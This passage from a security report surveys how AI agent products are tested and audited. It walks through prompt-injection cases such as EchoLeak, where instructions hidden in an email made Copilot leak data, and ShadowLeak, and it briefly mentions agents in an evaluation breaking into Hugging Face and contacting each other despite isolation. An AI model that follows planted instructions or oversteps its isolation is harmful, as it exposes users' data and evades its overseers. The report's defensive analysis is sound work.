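Even without that last layer, Copilot could have leaked data to an attacker who persuaded the victim to click a link. Together, the policy and the Teams service made the click unnecessary.

Microsoft deployed a fix on its own servers in May 2025, so customers did not have to do anything, and the details became public in June. Reddy and Gujral describe two of the changes. One repairs a component by removing the troublesome links and images from outside content before the model reads it. The other reportedly lets Copilot exclude outside messages from its context in some situations. This removes a connection between components and should also stop attacks with different wording, but Copilot then cannot use mail that its users may want to ask about.

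*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that the official severity ratings differ. Microsoft gave the flaw 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, although both describe an attack that requires no login or user action. Microsoft knew of no attacks on customers.

### What Microsoft knew before EchoLeak

Ravia's account mentions no earlier penetration test or red-team exercise, so EchoLeak is not evidence that an assessment missed the flaw. But Microsoft did have a warning. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a vulnerability in the same product from February 2024. An instruction planted in an email made Copilot search the user's inbox and put what it found into a link, in invisible characters. The user still had to click the link. Microsoft fixed the problem in July 2024, six months before Aim Labs reported EchoLeak.

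Other companies' products have faced similar attacks. Willison's blog post *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, named after Ravia's article, calls EchoLeak an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. This makes it hard to accept Reddy and Gujral's statement that such attacks had been largely theoretical. It also suggests that the 2024 fix blocked one attack route but left Copilot with the same dangerous combination of capabilities as the mail assistant.

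A related flaw, ShadowLeak, affected ChatGPT's web-searching agent, Deep Research, when users connected it to Gmail. An attacker could hide instructions in an email that made the agent find sensitive messages and visit a web address with their contents embedded in it. Because the agent ran on the provider's servers, the request carrying the data might not appear in the user's browser or in monitoring software on an employer's computers. An employer that tested only its own side of the connection could have missed the leak. Researchers reported the flaw in June 2025, and a fix followed in early August. Like the image-scaling demonstrations described earlier, it has no publicly known victims.

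### Two critical flaws at GitLab

GitLab makes software that development teams use to store, review and test code. Its Duo Agent Platform gives some of this work to AI agents. Julie Davila, GitLab's vice president of product security, reports in a talk abstract published by SANS, a security training organisation, that her team found two critical flaws in the platform, one before general release and one after. Both flaws let an attacker run code remotely, and neither came from prompt injection.

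Davila argues from this that the most serious vulnerabilities in AI products are in the software around the model, such as the code that converts data, stores credentials or hands work to another agent. She calls them "old bug classes, new topology". If she is right, red teams that concentrate on the model are likely to miss them.

The abstract does not identify either flaw. The later one is probably CVE-2026-1868, which GitLab (2026) disclosed on 6 February with a severity of 9.9 out of 10. Joern Schneeweisz, a GitLab employee, found it. InfoQ's *GitLab 18.8 Marks General Availability of the Duo Agent Platform* (2026) places the general release in January, so the dates fit, but GitLab may have found the flaw some time before disclosing it. The oldest affected version is 18.1.6, so the flaw was in the software before general release.

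According to GitLab's handbook, the platform's workflow service prompts a model, which returns a command. The service passes the command to a separate program, the executor, which runs it and returns the result. The service then saves a checkpoint, a record of the agent's progress, in GitLab's main application and prompts the model for the next step.

The split between service and executor is a security measure. *GitLab Duo Workflow*, the platform's design document (Griffith and Wawrzyniak, 2024), explains that agents have to run unchecked code. That code must not run inside the AI Gateway, the server that handles GitLab's requests to models.

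CVE-2026-1868 still let anyone with a login crash the gateway or run code on it by writing a flow definition. Users can supply these definitions to set out how an agent should carry out a job. The workflow service treated parts of the definition as a template, which is text with placeholders for a program to fill in. Template software can often evaluate expressions as well, so treating a user's text as a template may mean running the user's code. The executor could not prevent the attack because the code never passed through it.

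This still looks like an ordinary defect. It resembles SQL injection, and a tester with only the workflow service and a hostile flow definition could have demonstrated it. The flaw supports Davila's point that the model is not the only weak part of an AI product. It is weaker evidence that the weakness lies between components, although the connections between them explain why it was so serious.

GitLab repaired the gateway it hosts, then released new versions for customers who run their own. GitLab's *Securing AI together* (July 2025) describes a partnership with outside researchers to protect the agent platform. People were therefore looking for flaws about six months before general release, but this does not show that any of them examined flow definitions.

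Much less is public about the flaw that GitLab found before general release. Some kind of assessment worked, but the abstract does not describe the components, the method or the repair, so the case cannot help anyone choose a method.

### Other flaws in GitLab's AI features

Two later flaws fit Davila's argument. In August 2026, *CVE-2026-19889* (2026), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, described another problem in the AI Gateway. The gateway was again a confused deputy, because a user with access to the agent platform could alter the data that describes a model and so redirect the gateway's requests to an outside server. This exposed the gateway's credentials for Google's or Amazon's cloud services.

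The other flaw, CVE-2026-18252, concerned an agent based on Anthropic's Claude. According to Cyber Security News, the agent accepted configuration from an untrusted source, which let a user with few privileges influence the commands that GitLab's automated build and test system ran. A researcher reported it through GitLab's bug bounty programme.

GitLab has also had serious prompt injection vulnerabilities. Abdullahi (2025), in *GitLab Vulnerability ‘Highlights the Double-Edged Nature of AI Assistants’*, reports that Legit Security found one in the Duo assistant that could expose private source code and details of undisclosed vulnerabilities. eSecurity Planet's *Multiple GitLab Vulnerabilities Allow Prompt Injection and Data Theft* describes another, in which an attacker hid instructions for Duo's code review in comments on proposed code changes. The article ranks it as the most serious flaw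 fixed in that group of patches.

One vendor's AI features had critical or serious flaws of both kinds. Davila's two examples show that securing the model is not enough to secure the product. They cannot establish which kind of flaw is more common or does more damage, because they were not chosen as a representative sample.

The separation that designers rely on can also fail between agents. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, and the independent evaluator METR found that supposedly isolated agents had been in contact with one another.

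### LangGraph's saved records

GitLab built its workflow service on LangGraph, an open-source agent framework with more than 50 million downloads a month. Check Point Research found three vulnerabilities in the part of LangGraph that saves an agent's state so the agent can stop and resume later.

Two of the three LangGraph vulnerabilities form an exploit chain. One is an SQL injection in the code that searches saved records in SQLite, a small database. The other is in the code that turns saved data back into objects the program can use, which can run an attacker's commands if the data is malicious. This code normally reads data that LangGraph saved, so an attacker first needs some influence over what the database returns, which the SQL injection can provide. The third vulnerability is a similar injection in the code for Redis, another database.

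Each flaw has its own entry in the public catalogue, and separate tests could have found them. But a tester who had only the loading code might well have given its flaw a low priority, since only an attacker who can influence the database could exploit it. Kettle's doubt about bug bounties for a single web server's quirk also applies here.

Whether a product was at risk depended on how its developers had connected the parts. It was vulnerable only if they hosted LangGraph themselves with SQLite or Redis and let users choose the filter for searching an agent's history. LangChain, the company that maintains LangGraph, runs its own cloud service on PostgreSQL, which was not vulnerable. A customer using the SQLite version would therefore have learned very little about their own risk from a penetration test of the cloud service, even an accurate one. According to GitLab's handbook, its workflow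 service saves checkpoints in the main application, so GitLab probably did not depend on the vulnerable code either.

LangChain has patched all three flaws. Check Point's summary of the findings does not mention an earlier assessment of the code, so this case, like EchoLeak, is not evidence that an assessment failed.

### A review that missed an interaction

One case from 2026 with an earlier assessment on record involves the Coldcard, a device that the Canadian company Coinkite makes for storing bitcoin keys. According to OECD's *AI-Assisted Code Review Fails to Detect Vulnerability, Enabling $100 Million Bitcoin Theft* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, Coinkite used AI tools to review the device's built-in software. The tools missed a critical vulnerability in the interaction between software components, and attackers later stole more than $100 million in bitcoin.

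Unlike the other cases, this one has the full sequence of an assessment, a missed interaction and then a real attack. The evidence is thin, however, because the entry's summary is AI-generated and does not identify the components or explain how the connection between them failed. It is also unclear whether the tools examined the whole program at once or one part at a time. If they examined one part at a time, the method was at fault, and a better model might have missed the flaw too. Otherwise, the tools were not good enough at following data from one part to another.

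The AI was the assessor in this case, and the entry gives no sign that the wallet contained a learned component. The case is therefore evidence about code review in general more than about AI products.

### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The FBI blamed a North Korean group, and North Korea denied it. Binance's *Security Incident Update*, published the next day, gave the preliminary finding that an attacker seemed to have used an engineer's laptop to reach one of the company's services and submit withdrawals. Binance had found no evidence that the private keys to its wallets had leaked. If these findings are right, the attackers got Binance's own systems to approve the withdrawals without needing to break the cryptography.

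Constantin (2026), in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*, relays the fuller report that Binance published on 3 November:

- In June, an engineer on the wallet team found a developer tool through a search engine and downloaded a compromised version. Binance detected the infection, replaced his computer and reset his credentials. By then, the attackers had learned what he worked on and who his colleagues were.
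- In September, another engineer, who was looking for a new job, heard from a supposed project director at a company that did not exist. After several interviews, including a video call with a supposed chief executive, he downloaded a coding test that contained malware.
- On 20 October, the attackers used this engineer's computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to gain control of the systems that two wallet developers used.
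- On 29 October, they used stolen credentials to run a malicious script against the service that signs withdrawals. Within four minutes they had taken 233.46 million units of the cryptocurrency XRP from five wallets, and they then moved on to other currencies.

The June clean-up is the nearest thing to an earlier assessment in this record. Binance found a compromised computer and replaced it, which was the right way to handle that component, but the attackers kept what they had learned about the team. There is no comparable record of a test that covered the AI tool and the wallet systems together, so the theft is not evidence that a penetration test missed the path between them.

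### Was the AI tool the only new step?

In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, Ori Segal, chief executive of the security company Cybore, argues that the new element was the victim's AI, not the attacker's. The other steps used tampered software, a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused credentials and a deployment permission that was too broad. "None of it required a model," he says. He adds that the hack is the first large incident in which the public record raises the question of what attackers can do with a company's own AI tools.

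Segal is persuasive about the other steps, which a penetration tester would have recognized years ago. The AI step is harder to evaluate because neither he nor Constantin explains what the tool did. The attackers may have hijacked it with a prompt injection, or they may simply have used it from the engineer's computer, as the engineer could have. In the second case, the model might have behaved correctly, and testing it for prompt injection would have found nothing.

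It is more useful to ask why a tool that one engineer could use helped someone reach two other people's computers. If the tool had wider permissions than the engineer, it was a confused deputy, and a review of its connections could have exposed the danger. If it had the same permissions, an ordinary remote administration program might have worked equally well for the attackers, and the step was less novel than Segal suggests.

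Cabral (2026), in *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used*, reports that Binance has rebuilt systems and withdrawn credentials linked to the affected engineers. Those measures remove the attackers' known footholds, but they would not by themselves change what the AI tool can access. To prevent the initial infection, Segal mainly recommends running unvetted code only on a disposable virtual machine, a simulated computer that the user deletes afterwards. If the engineer had opened the coding test on one, the malware would probably not have reached the computer that the attackers used in October.

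### Who publishes cases, and why

Many of the people who publish these cases also sell security products. Ravia writes that existing public guardrails do not stop attacks like EchoLeak, then ends his account by offering Aim Labs' own guardrail. Segal's company makes a system for detecting suspicious activity in video calls, and the Binance attackers used a fake video interview. However, the virtual machine he recommends is free. SANS published Davila's abstract on the page for its course on penetration testing AI systems.

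The flaws were real enough that Microsoft, GitLab and LangChain all issued fixes. But researchers' incentives probably affect which flaws they look for and how they describe them. Ravia presents EchoLeak as the first known zero-click AI vulnerability, while Willison sees the same chain as a longer version of a familiar attack. A researcher who wants attention also has more reason to write up a theft that needs no click than a dull misconfiguration that exposes as much data.

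How a company delivers its product also affects whether flaws become public. GitLab had to tell customers who run their own gateway about CVE-2026-1868 because they needed to install the update. Microsoft could fix Copilot without any action by customers, but Aim Labs had its own reasons to make EchoLeak public. If a company's own staff find a flaw in a service that only the company runs, they can fix it without disclosing it.

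A count of published cases would make security assessments look worse than they are. When a test finds a dangerous connection before release, the developers fix it and usually have no reason to announce it. The earlier of GitLab's two flaws is public only because Davila chose to mention it. If the test misses the connection, an outsider or a thief may find it, and the failure then becomes public. The count would also leave out attacks that nobody has noticed, and ShadowLeak shows how data could be stolen without leaving a trace on the victim's side.

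Vendors could make their advisories much more informative by stating which assessments had covered the affected components before the vulnerability was found, and whether the connection between those components had been in scope.

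## Audit rules, testing guidance and surveys of security teams

Assessors rarely examine a connection between two components unless a rule, a contract or curiosity prompts them to. Audit rules cover connections, but mostly through records of who is responsible for each side. Newer AI guidance focuses more on whole systems, though much of it is voluntary or unfinished.

### Suppliers and customers in a SOC 2 report

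In a SOC 2 report, an independent accountant gives an opinion on a service company's controls, using criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. Business customers often ask for one before buying a cloud service. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a single date. A Type 2 report also covers whether the controls worked over a period, often six to twelve months.

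The company writes the description of its own system, and that description sets the boundary of the audit. If the company depends on a supplier, such as a cloud host, it can choose between two methods. Under the inclusive method, the auditor also tests the supplier's relevant controls, which requires the supplier's cooperation. Under the carve-out method, the description lists the controls the company expects the supplier to have. The auditor does not test those controls but does examine how the company monitors the supplier.

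The company can also leave some controls to its customers, such as closing the accounts of people who have left or keeping access keys secret. In SOC 2, these are called complementary user entity controls. In giving an opinion, the auditor assumes that customers and carved-out suppliers carry out the controls left to them.

This arrangement avoids wasted work, since thousands of companies may rent from the same cloud host and every company's auditor would otherwise have to inspect it. The host usually has its own report, so a careful customer can compare the controls assumed in one report with those tested in the other. This resembles the composition proofs described earlier, in which each component's guarantee depends on stated assumptions about its surroundings. The customer can find that each side expected the other to encrypt the backups, but is much less likely to find an interaction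 that neither side foresaw, because nobody wrote down an assumption about it.

The SOC 2 criteria mention penetration testing as one way for a company to evaluate its controls, but they do not require it.

### Common Criteria and composed products

Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating security products, directly addresses vulnerabilities that arise between components. A laboratory normally evaluates one product, such as an operating system or a smart card, against a written statement of its security functions. The standard has a separate class of requirements, called ACO, for a product that combines two previously evaluated components.

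The class distinguishes a dependent component, such as a database, from the base component it relies on, such as an operating system. The evaluation has five parts:

1. The database's developer states which services the database needs from the operating system.
2. The evaluator receives a description of the operating system's interfaces that provide those services.
3. The evaluator checks that the operating system's earlier evaluation gives enough assurance for this use.
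4. The evaluator tests the interfaces as the database uses them.
5. The evaluator looks for vulnerabilities in the combination and tries to exploit them.

The third step matters because the database may rely on a function that the first laboratory had no reason to examine. Both certificates can be accurate even if nobody tested that function.

The standard has three packages for composed products, and even the most demanding one considers only attackers near the bottom of the standard's scale of ability. Evaluators of a composed product may receive less design information about the base component than the laboratory that first evaluated that component had, which limits how thoroughly they can search for vulnerabilities. A composed product can therefore have a weaker assurance rating than either of its components.

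Smart card makers routinely use a related method, in which one laboratory evaluates the chip and another uses the first laboratory's report to evaluate the card software running on it. So auditing a connection is commercially practical, at least when the components are stable and one clearly sits on top of the other. An agent is harder to audit this way because its model depends on what the tools return, the tools act on what the model requests, and nobody has a complete description of what the model will do.

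### Two audited services and an agent

Suppose a company uses one service for support tickets and another for payroll, and both have clean Type 2 reports for 2025. In March 2026, the company connects them through an AI agent so that employees can ask about their pay. The agent reads each ticket, looks up the relevant records and replies. When a stranger writes to the support address, gives an employee's name and asks for that person's latest payslip, the agent sends it.

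This invented example needs no software flaw and no hidden instruction. The table shows how the responsibilities might be divided.

| Supplier | What its auditor tested | What the report left to the customer |
|---|---|---|
| Ticket service | Only the company's accounts can read its tickets, and replies reach the right address | What the company writes in its replies |
| Payroll service | Each access key opens only the records it is meant to open | Which permissions to give a key, and what happens to records afterwards |
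| Model supplier | Prompts and answers stay confidential | Which data and tools to connect to the model |

Every control in the middle column worked. The ticket service delivered the reply to the person who had written, the payroll service accepted a valid key, and the model supplier kept the exchange confidential. The company could remove the problem by giving the agent a key that opens only the logged-in employee's records, which would require no changes from the three suppliers.

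The company's own auditor might have caught the problem, if the company has one and the audit covers the agent. The list of customer controls in the payroll report could also have helped. But suppliers tend to write such lists with human users in mind, so the relevant item may require only that the customer restrict access to authorised staff. An administrator could honestly tick that item, since the company did authorise the agent and the stranger never logged in to the payroll service.

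A penetration tester with an ordinary email account could demonstrate the leak with one message, but none of the audits made anyone responsible for testing for it.

### When the model changes or a tool is added

A Type 2 report describes a past period, so a later change does not make it false, but customers learn less from it about the system they are using now. Suppliers often cover the time since that period with a letter from their management stating that nothing important has changed, but the auditor does not examine the letter.

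Auditors usually sample the changes made during the audit period and look for evidence that somebody tested and approved each one. If the change was a new tool, a test of that tool alone could satisfy the auditor. If a supplier replaces a hosted model without changing its name, the customer may have no record of a change for the auditor to sample.

Common Criteria is stricter, because a certificate applies to a particular version in a particular configuration. After a minor change, the developer can submit an impact analysis and keep the certificate, but a major change requires a new evaluation. Changes to a learned component are difficult to classify as minor or major, since a small adjustment can have large effects.

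Old tests quickly lose their value when a system changes. Adding one tool to the agent with 50 tools described earlier creates another 7,350 chains of three, which would take 1,225 hours to test at ten minutes each. Replacing the model casts doubt on the results for all the old chains, even though it creates no new ones.

OWASP's *Agent Security Regression Harness* is a partial remedy. Teams can use it to turn known ways of abusing an agent into automated tests, then rerun them after any change to the prompts, models, tools, memory or integrations. Once somebody had found the payslip leak, such a test could show whether a later update had reopened it. The harness cannot supply tests for combinations nobody has thought of, and OWASP still classes it as an incubator project.

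### OWASP's list for agentic applications

OWASP also publishes a list of the ten most serious security risks for agents. OWASP (2025) drew on more than 100 experts for the current edition, which it released on 9 December 2025 and labelled "for 2026". *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) introduced the list and named incidents for six of the categories.

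| Category | What goes wrong | Named incident |
|---|---|---|
| Agent goal hijack | Hidden text redirects the agent | EchoLeak |
| Tool misuse | The agent uses a legitimate tool destructively | Amazon Q |
| Identity and privilege abuse | The agent acts beyond its intended authority | None |
| Supply chain vulnerabilities | Somebody poisons a component that the agent loads while running | GitHub MCP exploit |
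| Unexpected code execution | Ordinary language leads the agent to run harmful code | AutoGPT |
| Memory and context poisoning | Corrupted memory changes later behaviour | Gemini memory attack |
| Insecure inter-agent communication | Forged messages mislead other agents | None |
| Cascading failures | A fault spreads through connected agents and tools | None |
| Human-agent trust exploitation | A convincing explanation wins approval for a harmful act | None |
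| Rogue agents | The agent conceals its actions or acts on its own | Replit |

Sotiropoulos and colleagues write that these risks are not theoretical, but they name no incident for four of the categories, including the two most explicitly about connections (inter-agent communication and cascading failures). Incidents of both kinds may well exist, since the post was an announcement and not a survey of cases.

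The cascading failures category is also narrower than it sounds. Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI* defines it as "a single fault propagating across agents, tools, and workflows", and SC Media likewise reports that OWASP uses the term for the amplification of an initial defect. An interaction vulnerability may have no initial defect. The payslip leak would fit better under privilege abuse, and a reviewer working through that category might well ask why the agent's key opens everyone's records.

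Sorting each incident into one category can hide the connections that made it serious. EchoLeak is listed under goal hijack, which describes what happened to the model but not how the data left through Microsoft Teams. Even thorough testing of the model for goal hijack would not reveal a route like that.

The list does not require testing, and companies cannot pass or fail it. According to the security company Aikido, its entry on cascading failures recommends testing multi-step plans before deployment. This is closer to a system test than most advice on AI, although a test of planned steps could omit steps an attacker would add.

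OWASP has since added to this guidance. In September, it released a new edition of its separate list for language model applications, along with an Agent Control Standard (OWASP, 2026). In November, it published *Securing Agentic Applications V2*, a guide for developers and defenders that covers assurance testing for single agents and groups of agents.

### NIST's unfinished overlays

US federal agencies choose their security controls from a NIST catalogue called SP 800-53. NIST is writing overlays that adapt those controls to AI systems. Its *COSAiS Use Cases* treats a single agent and several agents "working in concert" as separate cases, so NIST recognises that combining agents matters.

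The agent volume is not available yet. In January, NIST (2026) issued an annotated outline for predictive AI, with the examples of forecasting when machinery will fail and screening job applicants. It planned to publish full drafts of the overview and the predictive volume by the end of June, and to finish the series, including the agent volume, in 2027 if resources allow. The project's page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, was last updated on 20 October 2026 and lists no draft newer than the January outline. The update renamed the project because a September executive order required agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence".

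Three parts of the outline bear on connections:

- **Scanning.** Organisations should scan for vulnerabilities "at system deployment, after significant AI model or pipeline changes" and at intervals they choose themselves.
- **Impact analysis.** Before a change, they should consider its effect on the infrastructure, the software, the data pipeline and the model's behaviour. The outline warns that "minor configuration changes could significantly alter model behavior".
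- **Least privilege.** Services, models and AI agents should have only the access they need, as human users should.

The timing is sensible because a changed pipeline triggers a new scan even if the model stays the same. But vulnerability scanners mostly look for known weaknesses, and the payslip example contains none. The impact analysis and the least-privilege rule would be more likely to expose that leak, if someone asked how strangers could exploit the agent's access to payroll once they could write to the agent.

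The outline lists penetration testing only among further controls that NIST may include. It assumes that organisations already follow the catalogue's baseline for systems of moderate importance, but that baseline does not include penetration testing either. An organisation could therefore follow every control that the current draft sets out in full without asking anyone to attack the assembled system.

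The outline also suggests checking incoming data for commands, much as defenders identify SQL injection. This may work for sensor readings, which have a fixed format. It would be a poor model for the agent volume, given that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre has warned about comparing SQL injection with prompt injection.

According to NIST, organisations can adopt as many or as few of the overlays' suggestions as they like. A separate draft, a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that NIST (2026) released in November, may affect how testers work sooner than the overlays do. It concentrates on agents, with comments open until 18 December. A shared vocabulary would make it easier to write a particular kind of attack into a scope agreement.

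### ISO/IEC 42001 and other rules

A company can also obtain a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI published in December 2023. The certificate covers the company's management system, meaning its policies, responsibilities and procedures. It does not show that any product resisted an attack.

One of the standard's controls calls for the company to define and document how it verifies and validates an AI system, with criteria for using those methods. Another covers dividing responsibilities among the company, its suppliers and its customers. The company must also repeat its risk assessment at planned intervals and when it proposes significant changes. But the company chooses its own tests. A plan to test the model, the ticket service and the payroll service separately could meet the standard's wording, and so could a plan to attack all three together, so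 an auditor could find either plan complete.

Regulators of particular industries may demand more. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks in the United States, has written a framework for examiners who assess how banks use AI. The framework has separate sections on suppliers, cybersecurity, testing and internal audit (OCC, 2026). An examiner who followed the sections one by one could still miss a problem that spans several, but examiners can question the bank about all of them, which no single supplier's auditor can do.

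Security agencies do not yet trust the available tests. In May 2026, agencies from the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia, Canada and New Zealand advised organisations to start by giving AI agents low-risk tasks, and to assume that agents will behave unexpectedly until evaluation methods mature (summarised in Trent, 2026, *Operationalizing the OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*).

### Interviews and surveys of practitioners

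Interviews show more than rules do about what teams do in practice. For *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (2020), Kumar and colleagues interviewed people at 28 organisations about how they protected machine-learning systems, and 25 of the organisations said they lacked the right tools.

Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues (2022) asked 15 practitioners to describe and draw their machine-learning systems, then to explain where an attacker might strike. Participants thought about security across a workflow of connected components, whereas most academic research at the time focused on individual models. They also often confused attacks on machine learning with ordinary security threats. This confusion could still help someone search for interaction vulnerabilities, because an attack can combine both kinds of threat.

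In *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2023), Grosse and colleagues surveyed 139 practitioners about the attacks they had experienced and the ones they worried about. Respondents with prior knowledge of machine-learning security perceived the threats differently, so how a company judges its own risk may depend on whom it asks. Companies that had encountered threats, or expected to become targets, had more defences.

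Mink and colleagues interviewed 21 data scientists and engineers to find out why defences were missing, in a study also published in 2023. The paper's title quotes one participant: "Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy". The interviewees had little training or encouragement from their employers, found it hard to judge their risk, and worked in organisations that rewarded other goals. If the person who builds the model sees security as someone else's field, and the security team sees the model as a statistical matter, it can easily happen that neither takes responsibility for the connection between the model and the rest of the product.

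A later survey by Grosse and colleagues, *Towards More Practical Threat Models in AI Security* (2024), asked 271 practitioners how they used AI and compared the answers with the assumptions behind six well-studied attacks. Researchers often assumed attackers had more information than they would in practice. This is a reason for caution about some of the laboratory attacks described earlier, such as those that require adding examples to the training data.

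These studies help explain why a company might overlook a connection between components, but none measured how often companies test those connections. The samples were fairly small, the participants were volunteers, and nearly all the answers predate agents that can use many tools.

### Figures from companies that sell security

More recent numbers come mostly from commercial sources. Cobalt, which sells penetration tests, reported in 2025 that its customers had fixed 69% of the serious flaws its testers found, but only 21% of those in products built on language models. Customers may have been careless about the new products, or they may have had no fix to apply, either because prompt injection has no complete solution or because the repair was up to a supplier. In the last case, the connection between companies would be part of the problem, but Cobalt's percentages don't show which explanation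 is right.

*OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Apps Flags Five Attack Classes* (Cross, 2026) reports an October 2026 survey of 501 IT and security professionals in the United States by IRONSCALES, an email security company. The survey found that most organisations using AI agents had already had a security incident involving one. These incidents could range from a stolen password to an attack that combines three tools, so the finding is weak evidence about interactions between components. IRONSCALES also has a commercial interest in readers worrying about security.

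### What Microsoft learned from 100 products

*Lessons from Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025), from Microsoft's AI red team, gives a much closer account of practice. It draws on more than 80 operations covering over 100 products. A minority of the products were standalone models, and the rest included applications, assistants and plugins.

The team's first lesson is to understand what a system can do and where people will use it. Its testers begin with the harm an attacker could cause and work back to how the attacker could cause it. In the payslip example, they would start from the payroll records and ask who could get them out. A tester who started from the model might instead spend the week trying to make it produce offensive text.

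The second lesson is that attackers rarely need sophisticated mathematics. Simple prompts and ordinary software weaknesses often work, particularly in combination. In one case, an AI product that processed videos used an outdated version of a common video program, so a malicious upload could make the product's server send requests to internal addresses. As with GitLab's template flaw, testing the model would not have revealed this, but the defect was in one component and a good software scanner could have found it.

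The paper is good evidence that red teams should examine the whole product. It is weaker evidence about interaction vulnerabilities because it does not include a count of the flaws that needed more than one component. It also covers only one company's products, and that company employed the testers and decided what to publish.

A red team's tools can also limit what it finds. Microsoft's PyRIT, a free program, automates attacks on AI systems. Cloud Security Alliance's *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* explains that PyRIT does not natively represent an agent's state, permissions or tools. A tester can use it to simulate an agent's permissions, but the result does not show whether the real product enforces them. To test the payslip leak, the team would have to connect PyRIT to the working agent and check whether a payslip had left the company.

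### Comparing red teams' success rates

Red teams increasingly report the percentage of attacks that succeed, which customers may want to use to compare suppliers. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that such comparisons are often unsound. They treat each percentage as an estimate of an underlying probability, like the survival rate in a medical trial. Two estimates are comparable only if they refer to the same kind of quantity and both measure it accurately. For example, the two-year survival rate on one drug is not comparable with the three-year survival rate on another.

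Red teams can make the equivalent mistake by counting attempts differently. If each attempt on a model has an independent 5% chance of success, a team that tries every attack once will report a success rate of about 5%, while one that tries each attack up to 20 times will report about 64%. The rate also depends on which goals the testers choose and what judges whether an attack worked. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that the judge is often another program, which may be wrong.

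A success rate also depends on how the tested system is defined. The rate for a model without tools and the rate for the same model inside an office assistant are different quantities, even if both reports give the model's name. A customer can't reliably use the first to estimate the second.

### Is AI red teaming a branch of ordinary red teaming?

Since so many failures involve both models and ordinary software, it seems natural for one team to test both, as *From Firewalls to Frontiers* argues. A cybersecurity red team imitates a realistic attacker, who would exploit a weakness in either a model or a web server. The paper therefore treats AI red teaming as a specialised form of cybersecurity red teaming, which has already expanded to cover the internet, cloud services and connected devices.

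Its evidence comes from a review of 99 papers on AI red teams and 69 on cybersecurity red teams. All the AI papers described an attack on an AI component, and none of the cybersecurity papers did. None of the AI papers reported the early stages of cybersecurity red teaming, such as agreeing the rules beforehand or scanning the system. Published papers may exaggerate this split, because researchers tend to write up what is new. Microsoft's team, for example, attacked both AI and non-AI components.

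Others think AI differs too much from ordinary software for the existing system of reporting vulnerabilities to work. Some want separate reporting centres and bug bounty programmes for AI. Their strongest argument is that the usual process depends on a fix. A researcher reports a flaw privately, the company fixes it, and then the details become public, but many weaknesses in models have no known fix.

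*From Firewalls to Frontiers* replies that cybersecurity also has flaws it cannot repair, such as Spectre, a class of weaknesses in modern processors. Defenders cope by blocking particular attacks and adding layers of protection, though such flaws are far less common there than in AI. The paper accepts that reporting would have to change, and suggests treating an unpatchable weakness as a class and each way of exploiting it as a separate vulnerability.

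*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* also argues that testers concentrate too much on models, but it criticizes cybersecurity for a different reason. It argues that both cybersecurity and AI companies have reduced red teaming to attacking finished products. Military planners began the practice to challenge their own assumptions, and the paper calls for restoring that purpose. Besides tests of the model, it proposes reviewing the whole system at seven stages, from the first idea to retirement. At the design stage, for example, the team would ask how components might interact in unexpected ways and what could corrupt or intercept the data passing between them. Lawyers, policy experts and specialists in the product's field would take part.

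Testers who imitate an attacker can prove that a connection between components is dangerous, but they have little reason to try harder routes once an easy one works. Design reviewers can consider every planned connection, including those that a later scope agreement would exclude, and can remove one before anybody depends on it. They could have questioned the agent's access to every payslip, but with only a plan to work from, they could not have learned how often a particular model would disclose one.

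These methods are compatible, and the low overlap between methods in earlier experiments is a reason to use both. Staffing is the harder choice, because a combined team needs people who understand networks, software and models, and the interviews by Mink and colleagues suggest that such people were scarce in 2023. A company that keeps two teams can give them a shared target, such as a payslip, and let them pass partial findings to each other. If each team must instead report separately on its own components, the company repeats the division of work that left the agent unexamined.

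## Trials of designs that restrict combinations

No team can test every chain of calls that an agent with 50 tools could make, so some researchers try to limit the harm a chain can do. They put a program between the model and its tools. If the model follows a planted instruction, the program can still refuse the resulting call.

### One file, three steps

Most of these designs use information-flow tracking, which attaches a label to each piece of data and blocks actions that the labels forbid. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) uses labels with two parts, one recording whether the data is trusted or could contain an attacker's text and the other listing who may read it. When an agent combines data, the result is untrusted if any source is untrusted, and only people who may read every source may read the result.

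Suppose a stranger's email asks the mail assistant to send out a file that only the user and a colleague, Ana, may read. The labels change as the assistant works:

| Step | Label of the new data | Label of everything the model has seen |
|---|---|---|
| Receive the user's request | Trusted, anyone may read | Trusted, anyone may read |
| Read the mail | Untrusted, stranger and user | Untrusted, stranger and user |
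| Open the file | Trusted, user and Ana | Untrusted, user only |
| Send a message to the stranger | | Refused |

Two rules forbid the last step, and either is enough on its own. One allows consequential actions, such as sending a message, only if nothing untrusted has influenced them. The other requires every recipient to be on the list of readers. Like the worst-case rule for attack graphs, neither depends on how the email is worded.

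*Flowsh* (2026) presents an agent command shell with this kind of tracking. It also describes a looser policy that lets data out if either rule is satisfied. Under that policy, a user could send the file to someone not on the list, as long as no untrusted text influenced the decision.

Labels do not stop every leak. If an assistant orders a taxi only when the user's diary contains a hospital appointment, the taxi company may guess that there is an appointment even though it receives no text from the diary. Costa and colleagues guarantee only that secrets do not flow directly into public outputs. They considered full noninterference too restrictive because it would essentially forbid any publicly visible tool call after the agent had read a secret.

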